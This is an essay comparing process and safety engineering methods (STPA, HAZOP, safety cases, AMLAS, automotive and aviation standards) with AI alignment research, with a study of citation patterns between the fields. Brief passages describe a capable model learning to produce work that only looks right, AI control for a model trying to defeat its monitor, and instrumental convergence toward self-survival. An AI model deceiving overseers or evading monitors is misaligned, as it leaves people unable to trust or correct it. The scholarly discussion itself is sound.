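The evidence that STPA works better than the older methods is encouraging but limited. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes what she considers the best comparison with HAZOP, a 2022 study of the carbon dioxide removal system in a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team analysed the system before it went into service and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, caused partly by a missing valve closure that the HAZOP team had not identified as necessary. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire then analysed the same design, with less than half the people and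 less than half the time, and found the problem.

This account covers one plant and comes from the inventor of the winning method. In the 2018 handbook, Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every comparison STPA had found everything the traditional methods found and more. By 2026 Leveson was more careful, writing that there had been very few scientific comparisons and that the published ones had methodological weaknesses, though some of these had put STPA at a disadvantage.

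Some evidence also comes from software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which proposes using STPA on the most capable AI models, cites a pilot study at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and catching those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Learned components are harder to analyze with STPA than ordinary software. An analyst can read a program to find out why it might give an unsafe command, but the causes of a network's output are spread over all its weights. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed earlier applications and found that all of them treated a component as the smallest unit, so none covered the inside of the network.

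In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the analysis with experiments. They trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in a forest and divided its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. The method tests each phase separately under sensor noise, delays and wind, and the training is changed to address any weaknesses found. They say the method can't provide formal guarantees. The tests can reveal that a drone lands badly in a crosswind only if someone chose to vary the wind.

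### Removing the hazard

Once engineers have a list of hazards, they usually add safeguards such as alarms, backups and procedures. Kletz, who became widely known in the years after Flixborough, preferred to remove the hazard. *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, credits him with significant contributions to both HAZOP and inherently safer design. The title of his 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak", sums up the idea of inherently safer design.

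A company can keep less of a dangerous chemical, replace it with a safer one, or use it under milder conditions. IChemE gives the example of replacing a large low-pressure reactor with a small high-pressure one. A hole in the small reactor might leak faster, but much less would come out in total.

Engineers could also make the reactor with the learned controller inherently safer by adding solvent. Suppose the reaction would heat the mixture by 120°C if all cooling stopped. Starting from 80°C, the mixture would reach 200°C, far above the danger point. With enough solvent to make four times as much liquid to heat, the temperature would rise only about 30°C and stop at about 110°C, whatever the network did with the valve. But a batch in the same vessel would yield only a quarter as much product.

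The safety devices that engineers add can also fail. In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Leveson and Stephanopoulos note that none of the safety devices, including the scrubber, the flare and the alarms, worked that night, and that the company had turned off the refrigeration to save money. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, not a raw material or a product, and Kletz pointed out that the plant did not need to store so much of it.

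### Four strategies for machine learning

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, openly borrowed inherently safe design and three other strategies from engineering and applied them to machine learning. The four categories come from an earlier survey of engineering by the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson. Varshney's paper, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), came out a few months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

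He defined safety as reducing both the risk of serious harm, where the probabilities are known, and the uncertainty about it, where they aren't. Machine learning normally minimises average error on data like the training data, which leaves out the uncertainty. That is adequate for a website choosing news stories for millions of readers, but the uncertainty matters more when a model helps to diagnose a handful of patients.

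Varshney suggested making machine learning inherently safe by using models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome, so that a model can't rely on accidental patterns in its data. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) added that explaining a complicated model afterwards doesn't count as inherently safe design, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses. The analogy with Kletz is loose, because an interpretable model can still be wrong, although people have a better chance of noticing. A feed pump too small to overload the reactor is closer to what Kletz meant, since it limits the harm even if nobody understands the controller.

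**Safety reserves.** Engineers build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. The equivalent in machine learning is to choose the model whose worst shortfall, compared with the best possible model, is smallest. Suppose 90% of patients go to hospital A and 10% to hospital B:

| | Errors at A | Errors at B | Average over patients | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2% | 4% | 2.2% | none |
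| Model 1 | 2% | 12% | 3.0% | 8 points |
| Model 2 | 4% | 5% | 4.1% | 2 points |

Ordinary training would favour model 1. Someone who doesn't know which hospital will use the model should prefer model 2.

A safe-fail system stays safe when it fails. A fuse does this by cutting the current, and a model can do it by declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Varshney warned, as Kramer and Leonard had in 1990, that a model's confidence means little on inputs far from its training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh added that a person can't step in within milliseconds, so fast systems need something more like a train's dead man's switch.

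Procedural safeguards include training, audits and warnings. Varshney also wanted developers to open both their code and their data to inspection, because the data determine much of what a model does.

### The operator's impossible task

Safe fail and procedural safeguards both rely on people. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that is a problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper in the control journal *Automatica*.

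She wrote that designers often automate a task because they consider operators unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand also lose the skill, and then need it when the plant is behaving strangely. The automation may also hide a growing fault, as the network did with the clogged filter.

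If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", Bainbridge wrote. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most spending on operator training.

In 2014 a reactor at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands exploded during a restart. Leveson's account of it reads like an illustration of Bainbridge's paper. The automatic control system was set up for normal running and gave the operators little or no help with the start-up, the difficult part. They had no training in starting the plant. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, so when they thought the reactor was warming too slowly, they added heat. Everybody believed the liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with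 the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

Official advice contains the same tension. In a table of human factors, the US Department of Energy (2004) lists "fully automatic" control as an advantage for a plant and, on the next line, an "operator detached from process" as a disadvantage.

### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

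Operators can also have too much to watch. On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. The staff kept the unit running when they should have shut it down. About five hours after the trouble started, an overloaded flare line broke. Few people were at work because it was a Sunday. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid escaped, 26 people were injured, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

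The official investigation found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Industry guidelines published in 1999 put the manageable number at about ten in the first ten minutes of an upset. Each alarm may have seemed sensible to the engineer who added it, but together there were too many to be useful. IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary* recommends limiting the total to what an operator can effectively monitor.

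An AI system could sort such a flood and suggest what to do, but the plant would then have another controller that might disagree with the operator. In 2024 Rajeevan Arunthavanathan, Faisal Khan and colleagues described three kinds of conflict between AI and human operators in process plants. All three could happen at the example reactor:

- Observation: the network's sensor reads 80°C, and the operator sees 95°C on a separate gauge.
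- Interpretation: both have the reading of 95°C, but the network treats it as a normal response to catalyst and the operator fears a runaway reaction.
- Action: the operator stops the feed to cool the reactor. In training, less feed meant less heat, so the network closes the valve to save water while the leftover feed is still reacting.

Arunthavanathan and colleagues recommend analysing these conflicts before a plant lets people and AI share control. Giving the human the final say would not be enough, because the operators at Moerdijk added the heat themselves.

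### Overseeing a system that performs better

Alignment researchers study a version of Bainbridge's problem that they call scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise a system that is better at the task than they are. Her paper came out more than three decades before most alignment research, so she can't have taken the idea from that research.

As a remedy, Bainbridge proposed that if people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods, and at a speed, that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried something similar. They trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could check. People also became better at checking the solutions, but with the loss of efficiency Bainbridge had expected, since the model solved fewer problems than one trained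 only to be correct.

The operators she described had two advantages over many people who supervise AI. They could eventually tell from a reactor's temperature whether a decision was good, whereas the user of a language model may never find out that a long report was wrong. Their automation also had no tendency to mislead them. Alignment researchers worry that a capable model might learn to produce work that only looks right, because the people who train it reward what looks right to them.

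### How to argue that a system is safe

A safety case combines hazard analyses, test results and plans for operators into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people. AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their most capable models.

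Engineers start with a claim and divide it until evidence can support each part. For the example reactor, the main claim might be that the mixture will stay below 150°C while the plant runs within its operating envelope. One part is that the engineers have found the important hazards, with the HAZOP and STPA records as evidence. Another is that a backup opens the valve at 100°C if the network doesn't, with test results as evidence.

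A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument. The reviewer asks whether the backup uses the same temperature sensor as the network, because one fault could then make both fail. The reviewer also asks whether the tests included a second dose of catalyst. If nobody can answer, the engineers have to collect more evidence, change the design or make a weaker claim.

A safety case can do harm if nobody seriously challenges it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. About 40% of the hazards on their list were still open. Leveson cites the crash as typical of what happens when companies try to prove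 safety after they have finished the design.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) tries to counter this bias by replacing claims with questions. One question is whether a system can detect situations outside its training. A drone developer replied that they didn't have a complete answer and were assuming the drone would have some sort of anomaly detection. A claim that the drone detects unfamiliar situations might have hidden that gap.

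The University of York, where much of the work on safety cases has taken place, published a method for learned components in 2021. Richard Hawkins and colleagues called it AMLAS, for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, each with its own piece of the argument:

1. Describe the component's role in the system and the conditions in which it will work.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model. "Stay below 150°C" might become "open the valve to at least 80% within 20 seconds of any rise faster than 2°C a minute, with cooling water anywhere from 5°C to 25°C".
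3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. Justify the choice of model and how the developers trained it.
5. Test the model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the real system.

The second stage is often the hardest, because it requires translating a fact about the plant into a fact about a network's outputs. AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given, so if the hazard analysis missed the second dose of catalyst, a team could complete all six stages without ever testing for it.

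### Standards for cars and aircraft

Carmakers already had a standard for faults, ISO 26262, when they started selling cars that could brake and steer themselves. But a camera system can mistake a shadow for a pedestrian without being faulty in the ordinary sense. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

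The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer has to make the known hazardous situations safer, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. No amount of driving can show that no unknown situations remain, so the argument depends partly on the kind of statistics that Kalra and Paddock used for self-driving cars.

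ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It requires manufacturers to set safety requirements specific to the AI, control the quality of the data, analyze how the AI could go wrong, and make an assurance argument much like York's. They also have to keep monitoring the system once the vehicles are on the road. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

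Under aviation's usual software standard, DO-178C, engineers should trace code back to a written requirement, but nobody can do that for an individual weight in a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance therefore calls for "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training and the finished model's behaviour across the range of conditions it is designed for. In November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed specifications, mainly for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and opened a consultation that ran into 2026.

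The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service, and the agency plans to address the former first. The European guidance covers only models that stay fixed in use, so it would not cover NASA's modified F-15, whose neural networks kept learning in flight.

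## How often do the fields cite one another?

Nobody appears to have measured how often alignment researchers cite control theory, signal processing, reliability engineering or process systems engineering, or how often engineers in those fields cite alignment research. The numbers may well be low. But the studies that someone might quote to prove it measured other things, often across a different gap. Three gaps are easy to confuse:

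- **Engineering and machine learning.** The watermarking researchers who saw machine learning reinvent their attacks were looking across this gap.
- **Engineering and alignment.** The alignment community is a small part of machine learning, so machine learning as a whole could cite plenty of control theory while alignment researchers cite none.
- **AI safety and AI ethics.** Ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. Researchers have done most of their counting here.

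### What would count as low

Every field mostly cites itself, so a low number of citations to another field means little without a comparison. The usual method is to divide the number of citations from one field to another by the number expected if authors picked their references at random. Suppose a tenth of the papers in a collection are about computer vision. With random picks, a tenth of language researchers' references would be to vision papers. If 4% actually are, the ratio is 0.4.

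*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) applies this method to 573,126 citations among papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision. Each field cited its own papers 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, and cited each of the other two less often than expected. These three fields use the same kinds of neural network, and their researchers often work in the same buildings. A ratio below 1 between alignment research and chemical engineering, which have less in common, would therefore not be surprising.

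The size of a field also affects how often others cite it. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, estimated that safety research might make up less than 1% of all AI research. A later estimate was 2%, in *The state of global AI safety research* from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, where Toner and Acharya also worked. If 2% of AI papers are about safety, an engineer who cites ten AI papers at random has an 82% chance of citing none about safety. Most engineering papers would then cite no safety research even if their authors had nothing against it. The same explanation doesn't apply to alignment researchers who rarely cite engineering, because the engineering literature is enormous.

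### Engineering and machine learning

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this gap. Li, Jin and colleagues looked up the references of 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024 in OpenAlex, an open database that assigns each paper to a discipline. About 20% of the literature cited at the machine learning and general AI conferences came from engineering disciplines such as control and electrical engineering. Control engineering papers and papers at these conferences also cited each other heavily.

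If that is right, machine learning researchers never stopped drawing on control theory. But the discipline labels look unreliable. For research on web search, the same analysis attributes more than 80% of citations to computational mechanics, which normally means calculating how materials and fluids behave. Li and colleagues suggest that search algorithms depend on theory from that discipline, but a labelling error seems more likely, and similar errors could have inflated the 20%.

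An older study, *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019), followed AI papers back to 1950 and found that modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most strongly. The two results are compatible, since engineering can supply a fifth of the references without being the largest source.

Even a reliable figure of 20% would not answer the question about alignment, because a paper on robot arms that cites a control textbook would count just as much as a paper on whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

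### Engineering and alignment

Early counts of AI safety research looked mainly at growth and topics. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, for example, found a significant increase in activity from 2015. Toner and Acharya had data better suited to the question about engineering, a map of science that groups papers into clusters by their citation links. They found the safety clusters in four steps:

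1. They listed keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people.
2. They kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts and dropped any cluster where less than 40% looked relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

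A safety engineer would recognise several of Toner and Acharya's keywords, including "safety margin", "graceful degradation" and "failsafe". But the keywords leave out "runtime assurance" and "novelty detection", the terms engineers used for much of the relevant work. Toner and Acharya deliberately left out "distributional shift" because it appears throughout machine learning. Their rule that half the papers in a cluster must be about AI would also exclude a cluster of control engineers who publish mostly about ordinary controllers and occasionally about learned ones. The search could therefore find engineering work only where AI researchers were already in the majority. That suited their purpose of seeing how safety research was emerging within AI.

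The clustering also leaves the engineers' papers out of a list of safety clusters, because papers that cite each other tend to end up in the same cluster and fields that don't cite each other end up in different ones. Someone could use the map to count citations between the safety and engineering clusters, but Toner and Acharya did not report such a count.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked where engineers publish and found a field that looks much more like engineering. In November 2023 they searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates, and mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts.

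One of the four groups of terms on Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's map concerned control, or keeping a learning agent within its constraints when the environment is uncertain. Its terms included "stability" and "convergence", which also appear in proofs about adaptive controllers. Another group concerned classifiers that cope with noise and outliers, which they compare with reliability engineering. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety practice.

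That is a fair description of the subject matter, but papers can share vocabulary without citing one another. An engineer can write about safe reinforcement learning with guaranteed stability without having heard of the alignment community. The review also undercounts work from both groups. It excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one narrow application, which probably removed many about particular reactors or aircraft, and it did not cover the web forums where alignment researchers post much of their work.

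One reason the measurement is missing is that citation counts are hard to compare and interpret. *What holds AI safety together* maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers. The social science PhD students who wrote it seriously considered using citations, but decided against it because they could not find a convincing way to compare old papers with new ones in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. Citations are also harder to interpret than co-authorship, because a citation can be praise, criticism or a formality.

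Researchers can also look for engineering practices in alignment papers instead of counting citations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a plan to check at least 30 alignment papers for five markers of good practice, partly derived from safety engineering, with two people coding each paper. In early results, none of the papers on interpretability or on learning from human feedback included a worst-case evaluation. The sample is tiny, but the approach can detect borrowed methods, or their absence, where a citation count would not.

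### Safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, drawn from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Of all pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been assigned at random.

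Their evidence that the connection is fragile is weaker. They emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration is therefore unrelated to the division between safety and ethics, and probably reflects a few people who co-author with many others. By their keyword scores, 51% of the authors in the network had worked on both subjects.

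Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead of citation because they considered citations a noisy signal. They also warned that they had measured social and institutional separation, which is compatible with people reading each other's work. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) nevertheless cites their study as evidence of "citation homophily", a tendency to cite one's own side, although the study did not analyse citations. The same 83.1% figure could just as easily be misread as a finding about engineers.

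Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at whether AI ethics and AI safety papers refer to each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and had a language model score each from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed the 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both scales as disengaged.

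A paper that cites the other field in passing scores 2 for engagement and can still count as "disengaged". 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referred to the other field somewhere, so the 95.4% figure is not a citation rate.

The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers scored a sample of papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they were convinced, so the higher figures are not a fully independent check.

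A more basic reason not to apply these results to engineers is that some of the safety researchers who engage least with ethics may be the ones who engage most with engineers. Of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as genuinely bridging safety and ethics, none dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Safety and ethics overlapped mostly on human values and how a system might learn them, whereas robustness is one of the subjects on which alignment research is closest to engineering.

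### Two reference lists

Counting the references in two papers by hand gives an idea of how wide the gap between engineering and alignment might be, though it can't measure it. Two obvious choices are *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which offered a revised and expanded list of problems. Both papers set out what researchers should work on, so a reader might take their references as a guide to what is worth reading.

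In the count below, a reference is classed as engineering if it is a book or report about control, signal processing, reliability, process or safety engineering, or if it appeared in a journal in one of those fields. Sorting by title alone would misclassify papers such as "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning", which is about playing video games.

| | Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) |
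|---|---|---|
| All references | 170 | 210 |
| Control theory | 4 | 0 |
| Signal processing | 0 | 0 |
| Process systems engineering | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability and safety engineering | 0 | 3 |
| Engineering share | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Arguable cases | 6 | 6 |
| Share including arguable cases | 5.9% | 4.3% |

Counting the arguable cases more than doubles the share in both columns. For Amodei and colleagues, these cases are mostly works on verifying or tuning controllers that appeared in computer science or robotics venues. For Hendrycks and colleagues, they include three official documents about the Boeing 737 MAX and a review of alarm fatigue among hospital staff. Michèle Basseville's survey of change detection is hard to place even though it is one of the clear cases. It covers both signals and systems, and it counts as control theory here only because *Automatica* published it.

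Amodei and colleagues drew on some control theory for their own problems. They discussed using reachability analysis much as the Simplex architecture does, but they cited two other control papers for it and none of the work on Simplex. They added that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet combined reachability analysis with a way of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

In its section on related efforts, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also names a community that studies the safety of "cyber-physical systems", or computers that act on the physical world. The paper praises the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system, but notes that this community had not done much with modern machine learning, where such verification is often infeasible. The section does not mention reliability engineers, process engineers or the people who write safety cases.

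They borrowed readily from other disciplines. The same reference list has six works on methods from econometrics and four from control theory. For one econometric technique, the paper cites "Networks and economic life", a chapter by the sociologist Walter Powell, but the intended reference was probably to the econometrician James Powell. A citation count would record this as a link to sociology.

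Hendrycks and colleagues cite three engineering references. They use two of them, a 1984 report on aircraft safety and a book by Nancy Leveson, to support the argument that safety work should start early in a design. They cite the third, a handbook on failure mode and effects analysis, as an example of methods for hardware that did not carry over well to software, and they expect software safety methods to have the same trouble with machine learning.

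Their paper also contains engineering that the count misses. It includes a drawing of a "Swiss cheese model", in which several imperfect layers of protection cover one another's holes. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, developed that model, and safety engineers have used it for decades, but his name is not in the reference list. By 2021 the picture was probably so familiar that nobody thought it needed a citation.

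Machine learning researchers wrote both papers, so the count covers only citations from machine learning to other fields. Two papers are also far too few to show that interest in control theory fell between 2016 and 2021.

More recent papers draw on both literatures at length. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that alignment needs formal control theory, and cites both work on corrigibility (designing AI systems to accept correction) and textbooks on adaptive and optimal control. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) notes that safety filters already protect some AI systems, but says that control methods are difficult to transfer directly to AI in general. Papers like these show that alignment and control theory are not "noninteractive" in Swanson's sense, but they can't show whether such papers are common.

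### A count that someone could do

A better answer would take little work. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together* noted that Google Scholar lists about 5,000 papers that cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Someone could get a first estimate of how much of the paper's audience is in engineering by drawing 400 of the citing papers at random and sorting them by where they were published. If 5% came from engineering journals and conferences, the true share would probably be between 3% and 7%.

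To find out how often engineers cite the paper, the same person would need to divide by the number of engineering papers on learned components, which is harder to count. Counting how often alignment papers cite engineering would take even longer, because someone would have to go through the references of a few hundred alignment papers and decide which ones belong to engineering.

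## Why did the fields stay apart?

People who have worked in both engineering and alignment describe two separate communities. Francis Rhys Ward worked on a safety engineering programme at the University of York before moving to London to study how AI could learn human values. In *A tale of two research communities* (2020), he contrasts safety engineers, who set requirements for present-day machines and gather evidence that the machines meet them, with alignment researchers, who mostly think about machines smarter than people. He thought each community could learn from the other.

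Ward did not explain how the fields came to be separate. There are at least six possible explanations, most of them partly true. It is harder to tell whether the fields would have stayed apart even without these causes.

### Different words

Someone who searches for "out-of-distribution detection" is unlikely to find Bishop's 1994 paper on novelty detection. The table lists other pairs of terms with similar meanings, though some match less closely. "AI control" is alignment researchers' name for methods that keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to.

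| Engineers' term | Alignment or machine learning term | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | Out-of-distribution detection | The same task |
| Dual control | Exploration and exploitation | The same trade-off |
| Inverse optimal control | Inverse reinforcement learning | The same problem, with different methods |
| Common-cause failure | Correlated errors | Close |
| Runtime assurance | AI control | A similar design, but AI control allows for a model that tries to defeat its monitor |
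| Operating envelope | Training distribution | Loose: a safety claim should hold throughout the envelope, while the training distribution is only where the data came from |
| Hazard identification | Research on misspecified rewards | Loose: a misspecified reward is one hazard among many |

The last pairing comes from Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, a philosophical attempt to define the field.

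Shared words can also mislead. At York, "assurance" means producing evidence that a system meets its requirements, but in DeepMind's breakdown of AI safety, which Ward included in his post, it means monitoring and controlling a system while it runs.

Some ideas in one field have no common name in the other, so researchers have no term to search for. Two examples are persistent excitation, from control engineering, and instrumental convergence, from alignment research. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival.

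Researchers surely miss some papers because fields use different terms, but knowing the right term is not enough. The 2018 survey of inverse reinforcement learning used the term "inverse optimal control" but described something other than the problem Kalman had studied.

### Different machines and different mathematics

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig argue in their standard AI textbook that AI and control theory became separate fields, despite close connections between their founders, because each group took up the problems that suited the mathematics it knew. Control engineers had calculus and matrix algebra, which work well for systems that a few continuous quantities can describe. The founders of AI wanted to work on language and planning, so they turned to logic. *Control theory and cybernetics as the Foundamental* (2017) reproduces the textbook passage.

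Personal feelings also helped keep the fields apart. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 summer project. He later wrote in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* (1989) that he chose it partly "to escape association with" cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's name for the study of control and communication. McCarthy thought the field's emphasis on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

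The mathematical explanation fits 1956 much better than today, because developers now train neural networks with calculus and matrix algebra. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, who remarked in 2018 that Wiener's agenda had come to dominate AI under McCarthy's name for the field. By then, though, each field had its own journals and conferences.

The machines still differ. A reactor's controller has one job and a handful of measurements, whereas a language model has to deal with anything a user types. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* took few of its references from control theory, even though its running example was a cleaning robot, which any control engineer would recognise as a plant (a system to be controlled).

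In *Human-AI Safety*, the control researchers Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) try to close this gap by treating a chatbot and its user together as the system to keep safe. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot suggests putting it in a bowl. Nothing is wrong yet, but the child might choose a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. Like the car approaching the wall, the chatbot has to act while there is still time, by specifying a microwave-safe bowl.

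The fields also differ in temperament. *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), notes from a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, describes AI researchers as people who "just do stuff", patch bugs as they appear, and expect systems to get more robust as they get more capable. That approach is reasonable for programs that can fail harmlessly, but bad for safety-critical systems such as autopilots.

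### Different places to publish

Engineers publish in journals and write standards, which ISO and the IEC sell, often for a hundred Swiss francs or more each. A student who wants to know what IEC 61511 requires has to buy it or find a library that has it.

Alignment researchers' preprints and their two main web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, are free. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives some of their reasons for publishing this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said researchers outside universities told him they avoided machine learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too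 busy.

Price can explain only part of why the fields stayed apart. An alignment researcher might not read a standard because it costs money, but an engineer can read a forum for free, and Leveson and Thomas's handbook on STPA is free too. Price also can't explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel passed over the early work on novelty detection, some of which appeared in machine learning proceedings.

Peer review may matter more than price. A referee for *Automatica* reviewing a paper on a network that keeps learning would probably ask about parameter drift, which a commenter on a forum might never have heard of.

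### Different money and careers

Alignment research had its own donors as it grew. The largest was Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field that one person compiled by hand, reports that the foundation spent about $1.2 million on technical AI safety in 2015 and $81.7 million in 2021. Researchers with this funding did not have to convince a panel of control engineers that their work was new.

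AI had benefited from a similar arrangement. McCarthy thought American AI would have developed much more slowly if its founders had needed the approval of the electrical engineers and other scientists on advisory committees. Instead, ARPA, a new military research agency, funded them through an office run by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the AI safety community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a technology company. The student would not learn about safety cases or Lyapunov functions along that path.

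Ahmed and colleagues' account is convincing, but they deliberately studied only one community. An apprentice at a chemical company also learns from colleagues, goes to the field's own conferences and may never hear of alignment. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether alignment researchers are unusually closed.

Government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, by the count in *A genealogy of AI safety*. This shift may make it possible to test whether separate funding kept the fields apart. If it did, alignment papers with government grants should cite more engineering than papers with philanthropic grants, but nobody seems to have checked.

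### Different time horizons

An engineer certifying a valve this year has little reason to read about machines that may not exist for decades. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. On a scale of 1 to 5, agreement averaged 3.18 among academics and 1.86 among safety researchers.

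That gap is large, but the evidence for it is weak. The safety researchers' nine average scores in Field's survey are all consistent with a group of exactly seven people. The survey's respondents were also all AI experts, who may not think like process or reliability engineers.

The difference in time horizon explained the separation better in 2016 than it does now, because alignment researchers now spend much of their time on models that people already use. If it was the main obstacle, the fields should be moving closer together. AI companies' recent interest in safety cases fits that prediction.

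### Doubts about the other side

Some of the distance comes from people who know about AI safety research and are unimpressed by it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe object that this research often neglects how people specify, build, test and maintain systems, which is where safety problems are often worst and easiest to address. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe adds that the field relies on the tools that come naturally to computer scientists. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticizes many approaches to AI safety for confusing safety with making the product work better.

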